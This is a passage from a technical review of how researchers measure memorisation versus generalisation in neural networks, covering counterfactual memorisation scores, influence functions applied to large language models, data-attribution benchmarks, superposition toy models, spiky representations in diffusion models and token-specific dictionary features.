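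This measure applies to the model as a whole. It doesn't identify the weights responsible, and it didn't predict how often the model copied a particular image. For single images, Sule and colleagues compare the model with one trained without that image. They prove, under many assumptions, an upper bound on the difference in loss between the two models. The bound depends mainly on the loss curvature for that image in the model trained without it, and on the image's distance from the most similar training image.

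Sule and colleagues removed the ten most copied images together because training a new model for each image would have been impractical. The loss curvature for those images roughly followed the difference in loss for most of training, but late in training the curvature rose while the difference kept falling. They describe the bound as a plausibility argument.

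## Tracing an answer back to training examples

Sule and colleagues measured how much a diffusion model depended on certain images by training another model without them. The same comparison gives a definition of memorisation that works for any network. Feldman and Zhang (2020) used it to score each training example i:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = P(\text{right on } i \mid \text{trained with } i) - P(\text{right on } i \mid \text{trained without } i)$$

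The probabilities refer to repeated training runs, which differ in their random starting weights and in the rest of their training data. Suppose a network labels a photograph correctly in 95 of 100 runs that include it and in 10 of 100 runs that leave it out. The photograph's counterfactual memorisation score is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, which means the network labels it correctly mostly because it was in the training data.

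Doing two hundred training runs for every example would take far too long, so Feldman and Zhang trained each model on a random subset of the data. Each subset included some examples and left out others, so they could score every example using the same set of models.

In addition modulo 113, a network that only stores its training pairs would score about 0.99 on each pair, because it would have to guess the answer to a pair left out of training. A network that adds would score about 0, but other networks could also score this low. A bag of heuristics would score near 0 because each heuristic draws on many examples. So would a table that uses one entry for both a + b and b + a, if b + a stayed in the training data when a + b was removed. A network that gets an example wrong whether or not it trained on it would also score 0.

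### What reward models memorise

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) measures counterfactual memorisation in reward models. A reward model rates a chatbot's responses, and developers use the ratings to train the chatbot. The reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person has preferred one to the other.

The researchers took two collections of about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on 25 subsets of each. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. They averaged the probability that the models gave to the person's choice, instead of counting right and wrong answers.

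The reward models predicted people's preferences well for most pairs, whether or not they had trained on them. To find out how the other pairs differed, the researchers trained a small network to predict each pair's memorisation score from features such as length, tone and which chatbot wrote each response. The reward models seem to have learned heuristics, such as that people prefer responses that are longer or do what the user asks. They then memorised pairs that break these heuristics. In one collection, the preferred response in the most strongly memorised pairs was often very short, sometimes a single word.

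The models also memorised many pairs in which the person strongly preferred one response. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a poor use of memory, because a good reward model would handle clear cases with general rules and memorise only the difficult ones.

Only five runs leave out a given pair, so the standard error of the second probability can reach 0.22, which makes the score for any single pair unreliable. The features explained 39% of the variance in memorisation in one collection and 33% in the other. The scores also apply to the whole model, so they don't show which components hold the exceptions.

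### Estimating influence without retraining

Training a large language model from scratch 25 times would cost too much. An influence function instead uses a single trained model to estimate the effect of one training example.

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z when the weights are θ, and let J(θ) be the average loss over all N training examples. Now give z a small amount of extra weight, ε. The best weights become

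$$\theta^*(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[ J(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta) \right]$$

Removing z from the training set corresponds to ε = −1/N. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \theta^*(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

$$H \frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

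where H is the Hessian of J. Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss on a question q, with its answer, shows how that loss would change. With the sign reversed, so that a positive number means that z helps the model give the answer, the influence of z on q is

$$I(z, q) = \nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

The score is high when training on z would move the weights in a direction that also helps with q. The inverse Hessian divides each direction's contribution by its curvature. Suppose both gradients have a component of 1 in each of two directions, one with curvature 4 and the other with curvature 0.1. The first direction contributes 0.25 to the score and the second contributes 10.

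According to Merullo and colleagues, the directions used for memorised examples have low average curvature, so the formula should give them a lot of weight. The formula is also sensitive to errors in the estimated curvature of those directions. If a researcher estimated the curvature of the flat direction as 0.05 instead of 0.1, that direction's contribution would double.

If q and z are the same example, the score estimates how much training on that example improves the model's performance on it. Counterfactual memorisation measures the same thing by retraining the model.

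The full Hessian is again too large to compute, so researchers approximate it, often with EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one from data instead of estimating it as the product of two eigenvalues. Researchers usually also add a small constant, called damping, to every curvature to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero.

### What lookup and algorithms predict

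If a model looks up an answer, the training documents that most influence its output should contain that answer, and different questions should depend on different documents. If the model uses a general procedure, the influence should come from many documents that show the procedure applied to other cases, and the same documents should help with every question that needs the procedure.

Intermediate cases are also possible. If a model looks up last digits in a table, its answer to 36 + 59 should depend on documents that contain any sum with a 6 and a 9 in the units column.

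Researchers can check whether the answer appears in the highest-scoring documents, and they can compare the documents' scores across questions. Suppose each of five million documents has one score for 36 + 59 and another for 24 + 17. The two lists of scores should be correlated if the model uses a general method, but not if it looks up whole sums in a table.

### Quotations, clips and an invented president

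Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to four Anthropic research models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. They computed influence through the MLP layers only, and in most experiments they searched at least ten million 512-token passages of training text.

A test of whether the method would detect memorisation used six famous passages that a model could complete, including part of the Gettysburg Address and the opening of *Anna Karenina*. For each quotation, the 100 most influential training passages all contained nearly identical text, whatever the model's size.

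The top passage scored 0.452 for the Gettysburg Address but only 0.009 for *Anna Karenina*. A score of 1 means that one more copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the completion by about 2.7. The *Anna Karenina* score is probably low because the completion is short and so many documents quote it that another copy adds little. A memorised answer can therefore depend on many documents that each have a small influence. In that case, the sign of lookup is that they all contain the answer.

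Grosse and colleagues found no clear case in which a model had copied a whole sentence from a training passage, apart from famous quotations and passages chosen to test for memorisation. No single passage dominated the influence on an answer, but influence was spread very unevenly. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the question.

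The influential passages resembled the question in different ways depending on the size of the model. One question asked how many clips Natalia sold if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. A top passage for the smallest model was from a court case about the clips on a lift. A top passage for the largest model added up the friends of four girls to find an average. The smallest model's passage seems to have been influential because it shared a word with the question, and the largest model's because it used a similar kind of calculation. For simple facts, the top 100 passages often contained the answer for models of every size.

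The researchers also wrote new sentences about invented facts and calculated how much training on each would help the model answer a question. In one example, the model had to name the first president of the Republic of Astrobia, Zorald Pfaff. Sentences that gave the office before the name had a strong influence, even when reworded. When the name came first, the influence fell to about that of the name alone. This suggests that training on such a sentence would store the fact as a one-way entry, from whichever comes first, the office or the name, to the other.

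### Facts and reasoning in Command R

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to test whether models retrieve answers when they solve mathematical problems. They studied two versions of Cohere's Command R model, with 7 and 35 billion weights, both trained on the same data.

Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest and how tall it is, and 40 reasoning questions. The smaller model's reasoning questions were two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7 and questions about the slope of a line through two points. The larger model had the same slope questions, plus linear equations to solve for x. The researchers chose types of reasoning problem that the model solved at least 80% of the time when it wrote out its steps. They chose the factual questions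 so that the model got half right and half wrong.

They then ranked the same five million documents by influence on each response. The documents contained 2.5 billion tokens and came from all stages of pretraining, the main phase of training on general text. To compare long and short responses, they divided each influence score by the amount of information in the response.

In three of the four combinations of model and reasoning task, a document's influence on one question strongly predicted its influence on other questions of the same kind. The correlation was strongest for questions about slopes in the larger model. Most pairs of factual questions showed no correlation, and neither did most pairs of questions from different reasoning tasks. Questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning also mostly showed no correlation. Similar wording is therefore unlikely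 to be the main cause, though the formatting of the steps accounted for some of the correlation.

Next, they looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01%. For the smaller model, they found it for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, they found it for 30% of the factual questions and none of the reasoning questions. They counted a reasoning answer as found even if the steps were in separate documents.

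The sample contained the answers to some reasoning steps, but the documents with those answers had little influence. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found documents outside the top 500 that contained the answer to at least one step. For slopes and equations, it found only three such answers. A search of the top documents can't find an answer that isn't in the sample, even if the model memorised it, so the result for slopes and equations is much weaker evidence against lookup than the result for arithmetic.

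What the top documents did contain is better evidence about slopes. Documents that explained how to calculate a slope, with a formula or code, were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models are applying procedures learned from documents with similar reasoning, not retrieving answers.

One result went against the simple prediction that an algorithm spreads influence more widely than memorisation does. In the larger model, the top documents accounted for a slightly larger share of the total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones, although a typical document had less influence on reasoning questions, as predicted. Ruis and colleagues say that this could be noise, since the top document for the question with the most concentrated influence was irrelevant to it. They also suggest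 that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over all the documents that state it. The low score for *Anna Karenina* supports this explanation.

### Other explanations for shared influence

The correlations are also consistent with a bag of heuristics. If a neuron raises the logits of results that end in 5, then every document containing such a result can help train it, and those documents will affect the model's answer to every question whose result ends in 5. Researchers could test for this by comparing questions that share particular patterns, such as 36 + 59 and 46 + 29, whose numbers have the same last digits. If the model used a table of last digits, the documents' influence on 36 + 59 would correlate more strongly with their influence on 46 + 29 than on 24 + 17. If it used a single method for all additions, the two correlations would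 be about equal.

The scores may also depend more on how the model writes than on how it calculates. Ruis and colleagues measured influence on the whole response, including phrases such as "let's multiply the result by 7". Documents that teach this way of presenting a solution could rank highly even if the model looked up 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 × 7 = 21 as memorised facts.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) calculates a document's influence on a correct sentence and subtracts its influence on an incorrect sentence that is otherwise the same. A researcher could do this for (7 − 4) × 7 by comparing the written solution that ends in 21 with one that ends in 24. Influence on the shared wording should mostly cancel, leaving the documents that make the model more likely to answer 21 rather than 24.

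The five million documents are also only a sample. The models might rely on rare documents outside the sample, in which case its top documents would be relatively unimportant. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because the top documents were clearly relevant to the questions and the correlations were so consistent. It also seems unlikely that a model would depend on rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers.

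### How accurate are the scores?

The derivation assumes that the loss has only one minimum and that training has reached it. With large networks, developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. Basu and colleagues (2021) found that influence functions were inaccurate for deep networks, and *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found them fragile, numerically unstable and less accurate on larger networks.

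Bae and colleagues (2022) traced most of the error to these two assumptions. They showed that influence functions instead approximate how the model would change if training gave z extra weight but penalised any move away from the current weights and outputs. Grosse and colleagues compared their influence scores with this quantity and found that EK-FAC approximated it about as well as a much slower standard method. The comparison doesn't show how the model would have behaved if z had been left out of training.

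Influence functions can mislead when used to tell lookup from an algorithm, because the examples that caused a rule to form may have little influence once the network has learned it. After grokking addition, for example, a network gets every training pair right with high confidence, so the gradient for each pair is tiny, even though the network would not have learned the rule without those pairs. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss changes such as the formation of complex circuits.

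The scores are still informative about groups of documents. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on reasoning and reading comprehension, removed the most influential documents from the fine-tuning data, and trained it again. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents chosen at random or by gradient similarity alone.

The linear datamodeling score, a common measure of accuracy, extends this test to many groups. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, researchers train models on random subsets of the data and predict each model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset. They then check how closely the order of the predicted outputs matches the order of the real ones. Adding the scores assumes that examples act independently. This assumption fails when two documents state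 the same fact, because removing only one may change nothing even though removing both erases the fact.

### Benchmarks with a known source

Researchers can test the scores more directly by teaching a model something it could only have learned from certain documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts. In one task, the model learned that a made-up function always returns the same value. In the other, it learned rules for sorting objects, such as which queue a stalled vehicle belongs in. The test questions used wording that never appeared in training. For a fact taught by N documents, they counted how many of those documents were among the N highest-scoring ones.

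For the made-up functions, EK-FAC found 70% of the right documents when each fact had one document but 45% when each had 50. Another gradient method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to less than 10%. For the sorting rules, no gradient method found more than 32%. BM25, a standard search method that matches words, did well on both tasks, partly because each invented fact had distinctive words.

An inaccurate method can make influence look more spread out than it is, which is a reason for caution when reading the Command R study. Yu and colleagues knew which documents taught the sorting rules. If they hadn't, they might have seen other documents fill the top of the list and concluded that the model had drawn on a wide range of text.

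They traced part of the problem to tokens that the model already predicts with confidence. If the model gives the next token a probability p, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla L = (1 - p)\, \nabla L_{\text{odds}}, \qquad L_{\text{odds}} = -\log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At p = 0.99, the factor in front is 0.01, so a token that states the fact may add almost nothing to the document's score. The usual method also adds up contributions from every token in the document, so hundreds of irrelevant tokens obscure the few important ones. Yu and colleagues switched to the second loss and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents mixed in, these changes raised the share of the right documents that a simple gradient method found from 1% to 100%. With only one of the changes, it found 30% or 35%.

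Language models tend to predict small sums confidently, so a document that contains 7 − 4 = 3 might have little measured influence even if the model learned the sum from such documents. This could explain some of the difference that Ruis and colleagues found between arithmetic and obscure facts. They divided each document's score by the size of its gradient before searching for answers, which helps if the whole document is easy to predict, but not if one predictable sum appears in a document that is otherwise hard to predict. Repeating the search with Yu and colleagues' two changes would show how much of the difference remains.

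Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on models trained from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the text and another without the sentences that showed a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. If only the first model handles the property correctly, it must have learned the property from the missing sentences, so influence functions should rank those sentences highly. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but not all of them showed the property. The share that did, and the way the others were relevant, varied with the property, the size of the model and the method used to approximate the Hessian.

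A result that appears with only one attribution method needs checking with another. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim.

### Scores for one component

Influence scores for a whole model can fail to reveal a lookup table inside a larger algorithm. For example, a model that computes 36 + 59 by column addition uses a general procedure, so many other training sums should influence its answer. But the component that supplies 15 for 6 and 9 should depend mainly on training sums with those two digits in the same column. Researchers need to measure influence through that component alone to see this dependence.

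The formula needs only a small change. If c stands for the weights of one component, its score is

$$I_c(z, q) = \nabla_c L(q)^\top H_c^{-1} \nabla_c L(z)$$

∇_c is the gradient with respect to those weights, and H_c is their part of the Hessian. The score estimates how much giving z more weight would help with q if training could change only this component. K-FAC and EK-FAC treat layers as independent, so the score for the whole model is the sum of the scores for its layers. Researchers who use them therefore get a score for every layer without extra computation.

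Grosse and colleagues found that influence, averaged over 50 questions, was spread about evenly across the layers of their largest model. But it was strongest in the upper layers for quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for mathematics and programming.

They also ranked passages by their influence through each third of the layers separately. For the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" and the completion "the Consumer Price Index", the top passages for the lower and upper thirds mentioned that index. The top passage for the middle third didn't mention it, but discussed other economic measures, such as consumer confidence and the trade deficit.

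The scores show where a change to the weights would affect the answer, which may not be where the model stores it. Dankers and Titov found that gradients were poor at locating memories they had planted in known layers. The scores therefore don't establish that the upper layers look up answers and the middle layers process more general information.

Kounavis, Dia and Ramazanli (2023), in *On Influence Functions, Classification Influence, Relative Influence, Memorization and Generalization*, worked out when influence scores computed on one part of a network approximate those for the whole network. They divided a network into a large feature extractor and a small classifier. The classifier's scores are a good approximation if its weights account for the largest eigenvalues of the whole network's inverse Hessian, which correspond to the flattest directions of the loss. The three researchers also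 note that a classifier's score doesn't measure the effect of leaving the example out of training, because the classifier trained together with the rest of the network. According to Grosse and colleagues, Feldman and Zhang found that influence computed on a single layer didn't capture an example's overall influence.

To classify one component, a researcher needs scores that are accurate for that component, even if they differ from the whole network's scores. Grosse, Ruis, Yu, Sindlinger and their colleagues tested the accuracy only of scores for whole models, so their results don't show whether scores for a single component are accurate. One direct check would be to freeze every weight outside the component, continue training with one document counted more heavily, and compare the actual change in the answer with the predicted change.

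Influence scores could also be checked on Doshi and colleagues' networks for addition modulo 97, where experiments have already shown which neurons memorise wrong labels and which carry out the rule. For a mislabelled pair whose wrong label the network reproduces, influence through the memorising neurons should come mostly from that pair. For a correctly labelled pair, influence through the other neurons should come from many pairs, and the same pairs should help with other sums. If the scores didn't show this difference in a network where the answer is known, they would be poor evidence about a component of a language model.

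## Features that stand for single training examples

Influence scores start from a training example and estimate its effect on the weights. The reverse approach starts from the trained network and looks for example-specific features, which are directions that each represent a single training example. Memorisation should produce such features, because to give an arbitrary answer to one case, a network has to distinguish it from the others, which it can't do using properties that many cases share. Henighan and colleagues suggested that networks store these features in superposition, and tested this on a network small enough to plot.

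### Ten thousand features through two neurons

The network compresses a list of 10,000 numbers into two and then rebuilds the list. Each number is the strength of one feature. It is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1, so a typical example has about ten active features. The researchers scale every example to length 1. For an example x, the network computes

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

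where W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x′ and x. In the earlier work on superposition by Elhage and colleagues, the supply of examples was unlimited. Here the network trained on the same T examples for 50,000 updates.

Each feature's column of W is a point in the plane. When T was small, these points formed no recognisable pattern, but the hidden vectors h of the training examples formed a regular polygon with T corners, one for each example. When T was large, five of the features formed a pentagon, and the network largely did not represent the other 9,995.

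The loss on new examples was highest between these two regimes, so adding data first made the network worse and then better, which is a form of double descent. The rise in loss was larger after longer training and disappeared with very strong weight decay. Wrong labels often contribute to double descent, but this task has none. Its unavoidable error comes from squeezing 10,000 features into two numbers.

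In an online discussion of the paper by Henighan and colleagues, one commenter questioned whether the memorising solution is really less general, because when there are fewer examples than features, a few fixed patterns describe the data more simply than 10,000 features do, and the training data don't determine which description is true. A member of the team replied that only the solution with general features did better than chance on new examples. That settles the question for this toy data, but the answer depends on how the researchers generated the data.

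Language models seem to have a similar turning point. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that models trained on random strings of bits showed double descent exactly when the data began to exceed their capacity of about 3.64 bits per weight. At that rate, about 24,000 weights could hold the full table for addition modulo 113. On real text, the models memorised until they were full and then began to learn reusable patterns. The paper also predicts that most modern language models have trained on too much data to tell reliably whether an average passage was in their training data. If so, example-specific features in these models should mostly belong to repeated or unusual passages.

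### How much room an example gets

To follow the change from one regime to the other, Henighan and colleagues defined the dimensionality of a training example:

$$D_i = \frac{\|h_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat{h}_i \cdot h_j)^2}$$

Here ĥᵢ is hᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all training examples, including i itself. The denominator measures how much all the examples together use the direction of example i.

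If hᵢ is orthogonal to every other hidden vector, only its own term remains in the sum. That term equals ‖hᵢ‖², so the example scores 1 and has a whole dimension to itself. If n examples share a hidden vector orthogonal to all the others, the sum contains n such terms and each example scores 1/n. If the hidden vectors form a regular polygon with T corners, each example scores 2/T, an equal share of the two dimensions, and the small datasets gave this value.

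The second case is a problem for using the measure on language models, because they often memorise passages that occur many times in their training data. If a passage has 100 copies, each scores at most 0.01, even if no other text uses the passage's direction. Researchers would have to remove the duplicates before computing the scores, and near-duplicates would lower the scores in much the same way.

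### Between the two regimes

For datasets of intermediate size, neither individual examples nor features took up much of the network's representational space, and the researchers couldn't tell what the network was doing. Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, replicated the experiment and found the same pattern. But his intermediate range ran from about 100 to 20,000 examples instead of 700 to 5,000, and nobody could explain the difference.

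This was a worry because most interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, assume that networks represent features as directions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), which describes its results as preliminary, attributes the intermediate regime to training that failed to find the best solution. After trying many learning rates, the researchers found that memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, and that general features gave a lower loss beyond that. The original networks that generalised from 10,000 examples had therefore missed a memorising solution that fitted their training data more closely. Whether example-specific features form thus depends on which solution training finds, as well as on the amount of data. The researchers expect such failures to be much less common in realistic models, which have many more dimensions.

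The memorising solution also changed as the data grew. Two random examples share an active feature only about 1% of the time, so with fewer than about 1,000 examples there is little overlap, and each example can have its own direction. With more examples, the overlaps add up, and the network begins to give one direction to a cluster of examples that share features. Such a direction is more general than a table entry for one example but less general than a feature of the whole domain, which puts it about where a heuristic would be on the scale from lookup to algorithm.

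### Special cases beside general features

In an extension published with Henighan and colleagues' paper, Jermyn also tested the effect of repeating some examples. He included one example five times in a dataset of 30,000, where the network would normally learn five general features. That example occupied one corner of the pentagon, and four general features remained. When he repeated more than five examples, they occupied all five corners. So a network can hold general and example-specific features in the same layer, and the example-specific ones can displace the general ones.

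He estimated how many copies it takes by comparing what the network gains from each kind of feature. If a feature is active with probability p, it appears in about Tp of the T examples, and learning it reduces the error on all of them. An example drawn from N features has about Np of them active, so storing an example that occurs R times removes about RNp errors of the same size. Storing it is the better choice if

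$$RNp > Tp, \qquad \text{or} \qquad R > \frac{T}{N}$$

This ignores constant factors. In Jermyn's larger datasets, the boundary was close to R = 0.4 T/N, which is ten copies for 250,000 examples and 10,000 features. The smaller datasets needed more than T/N copies. If anything similar holds for language models, the number of copies needed to memorise a passage should rise with the size of the training set.

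In two dimensions, a researcher can see which corner belongs to the repeated example. In a larger network, they would have to distinguish a direction that represents only that example from an unusual combination of general features, since either can produce activations that no other example has.

### Special cases in a digit classifier

Chris Olah, one of the team, proposed a version of the measure for ordinary networks. A memorised image will usually activate some general features as well, so its hidden vector won't be orthogonal to the others even if part of it is private. His maximal data dimensionality therefore searches for the direction v in which the example stands out most:

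$$D_i^* = \max_v \frac{(v \cdot h_i)^2}{\sum_j (v \cdot h_j)^2}$$

Olah computed this score for each image in a network with 512 hidden neurons, trained on handwritten digits. Most images had similar scores, but a few scored almost 100 times as high, and these tended to be strange-looking digits. He thought the network might have memorised them, but called the evidence far from conclusive.

There is a mathematical reason for caution. The maximum has an exact solution, which statisticians call leverage:

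$$D_i^* = h_i^\top \Big( \sum_j h_j h_j^\top \Big)^{-1} h_i$$

The formula contains only activations, so the score doesn't depend on what the network does with them. The scores of all the examples add up to the number of dimensions that the activations span. For 512 neurons and 50,000 images, the average is therefore at most about 0.01, whatever the network has learned. With fewer images than neurons, every image can score 1. Only the differences between examples are informative, and the sample must have many more examples than the layer has neurons.

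In follow-up experiments on digit classifiers, networks that differed only in their random starting weights ranked the images similarly, with rank correlations above 0.87, so the measure is at least consistent. But the ranking was already much the same before training, when a network can't have memorised anything. Weight decay, which discourages memorisation, made almost no difference. Images that the network still misclassified had scores across the whole range and were slightly more common among the high scores, although the network clearly hadn't stored their labels.

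The score therefore seems to measure mainly how unusual an image is. Unusual images are more likely to be memorised, which would explain why the results look right. A commenter in the online discussion wanted to see the same curve for held-out images, which would be a good control. If unusual held-out digits score as high as unusual training digits, the measure can't be detecting memorisation.

### Spiky representations in diffusion models

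In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) worked out how memorised images should be represented inside a small network, then looked for the same pattern in large image generators. The small network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and is trained to remove random noise from training images, which is also the basic task of a diffusion model.

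Their theorem applies when the training images form tight clusters whose averages point away from one another. The loss then has a local minimum (a setting of the weights that no small change can improve) in which each cluster has its own group of hidden units, whose weights capture the main directions of the images in that cluster.

Suppose every image is its own cluster and there are at least as many units as images. Each image then gets one unit, whose weights are a rescaled copy of the image. A noisy version of the image strongly activates that unit and hardly any others. The researchers call this a spiky representation. If each cluster contains many images and there are far fewer units than images, the weights represent what the images have in common, and each image activates several units moderately. A dataset with some duplicated images and many varied ones can produce both arrangements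 in one network, much as in Jermyn's experiment.

When the researchers trained such networks on five photographs of faces, the weights looked like those photographs, but with 10,000 they captured general patterns and the networks could generate new faces.

The theorem shows that these solutions exist but not that training will find them, although networks trained with several methods did find them. Its assumption is also restrictive, because at most d + 1 vectors in a d-dimensional space can all point away from one another. When the five faces overlapped more, the network stored directions that together spanned the images instead of a copy of each image. The theorem also gives every memorised image its own unit, whereas the toy network of Henighan and colleagues fitted many examples into two units. Memories stored in superposition like this need not produce a spike in any single unit.

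To detect memorised images, Zhang and colleagues add a little noise to a generated image, run it through the model with an empty prompt and record the activations in one intermediate layer. They classify the image as memorised if the standard deviation of these activations is above a threshold. A few very large activations among many small ones give a high standard deviation.

| Model and training images | Memorised image scores higher than a novel one | Memorised images found, with 1% false alarms | Same, for an earlier method that needs no prompt |
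|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, LAION | 98.7% | 96.1% | 91.5% |
| DiT, part of ImageNet | 99.5% | 91.2% | 52.8% |
| EDM, CIFAR-10 | 99.8% | 98.4% | 1.3% |

On Stable Diffusion, an older method that uses the prompt did equally well. The other two tests were easier than real use. The researchers counted an image as memorised if its similarity to the closest training image was above 0.9 and as novel if it was below 0.5, and left out everything in between. The CIFAR-10 test had only 100 images of each kind, so a 1% false-alarm rate corresponds to one image.

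Standard deviation also doubles if every activation doubles, so it could reflect overall strength instead of concentration. But other measures separated the images about as well, including one that doesn't depend on overall strength. The fourth power of that measure is the inverse participation ratio. In Doshi and colleagues' networks, a high ratio marked the neurons that followed the rule, because it measured concentration on a few frequencies, whereas here concentration on a few units indicates memorisation. Researchers therefore need to know what the units stand for before they can treat a concentrated representation as evidence of either memorisation or rule-following.

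A memorising network also produced spiky representations for faces it had never seen. An unseen face activates the units for the stored faces it most resembles, and the network returns an image like one of its training images. Spikes are therefore poor evidence that the input was in the training data, but better evidence that the network is using stored images, since they appear whenever it does.

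The researchers also tried to change the style of an image as Stable Diffusion generated it, by adding the average activations of 100 images in the new style. As they increased the strength of the added activations, novel images changed gradually, while memorised ones changed abruptly past some threshold. A lookup table should change abruptly because it has nothing between its entries. However, the evidence is a set of example pictures, with no count of how often each kind of change occurred.

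### Whether one image has one feature

A high standard deviation shows that a few units are very active, but several memorised images could share those units. Hintersdorf and colleagues found some shared neurons in Stable Diffusion. Switching off two of them stopped the model from copying the same layout for several prompts about iPhone cases. For some of the most strongly memorised prompts, though, copying depended on many neurons in several layers.

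*Finding DoRI* reports divergent activations, so there may not be a single fixed pattern for each image either. That result doesn't contradict the spiky representations, because Zhang and colleagues use an empty prompt and an almost finished image. Several routes could lead from the text to one stored image and converge only near the end. Researchers could check this by generating a memorised image from several different inputs and seeing whether the same units spike each time. They would also need to check that other memorised images don't activate those units.

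### Rare kinds and repeated facts

A feature that fires on exactly one training example may still be general. Suppose a training set of 50,000 photographs includes only one of a snow leopard. A feature for snow leopards and a feature for that particular photograph would both fire only on that photograph. Testing the network on new pictures of snow leopards would help to tell the two features apart, because the snow leopard feature should fire on all of them and the photograph feature only on those very similar to the original.

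During training, there is no way to tell from a single example whether it comes from a rare kind that will appear again or is an outlier that never will, as Feldman (2019) points out in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. To get the rare kinds right, a learner therefore has to memorise the outliers too. Feldman calculates how much not doing so raises the error rate for data with 50,000 kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only example of their kind. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner, whose error rate is about 15% if there are ten possible answers.

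Feldman also assumes that what a network learns about one example affects its answers on others of the same kind, as in a nearest-neighbour method. A memorised photograph of one snow leopard can then help the network recognise another, so recognising a few new snow leopards wouldn't prove that the network has a general feature for them.

A network can look up many memorised answers even if none of its features stands for a single training example. For example, a feature that links France to Paris stores a memorised fact, but it may fire on thousands of training texts, none of which has its own feature.

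The same difficulty came up over Bible verses in the online discussion of the toy model. One commenter argued that a verse quoted in many documents is a real regularity of the data, like a common pair of words. A member of Henighan and colleagues' team still called it memorisation, using the word for a feature that fires when the preceding tokens match one exact sequence and predicts the next token.

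Another commenter proposed a definition that covers both single and repeated examples. It depends on how complicated a rule must be to select documents whose removal from the training data would make the model lose an ability. If removing every document that contains a certain string is enough, the model had memorised. If the rule has to select every document about frogs, including those that never use the word "frog", the rule is generalising, and so was the model. The definition also needs a limit on how many documents the rule may remove, since deleting every text that contains a common word would destroy almost any ability.

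## Measuring how token-specific a dictionary feature is

Features that stand for a single training example are hard to find in a language model, but dictionary features that seem to stand for a single token are common. A feature is token-specific if it fires on one token or a handful, whatever the context, which makes it look like a row of a lookup table. In one sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 124 million weights, one feature fires on "told", another on "example", and another on "recipe" and "recipes". Such features also appear in networks that have learned nothing, and the number that researchers find depends on how they measure and how they trained the dictionary.

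### Entropy and concentration

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, run a model on held-out text and record the current token each time a feature fires. If π(v) is the share of firings that occur on token v, the feature's token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v) \ln \pi(v)$$

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. If a feature fires 97 times on one token and once on each of three others, the main token contributes −0.97 ln 0.97 ≈ 0.03 and each of the others contributes −0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.046, so the entropy is about 0.17. A feature that fires equally often on 100 tokens has an entropy of ln 100 ≈ 4.61.

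A simpler measure is the share of a feature's activation that falls on its top 30 tokens. If the feature is equally strong each time it fires, the two measures compare as follows:

| When the feature fires | Entropy (nats) | Share on top 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 97 times on one token, once on each of three others | 0.17 | 100% |
| equally on the seven weekdays | 1.95 | 100% |
| half the time on one token, otherwise equally on 1,000 others | 4.15 | 51% |
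| equally on 100 tokens | 4.61 | 30% |

The share doesn't distinguish a feature for one word from a feature for thirty. Entropy does, but its value is similar for a feature with one dominant token and many stray activations and for a feature with no dominant token.

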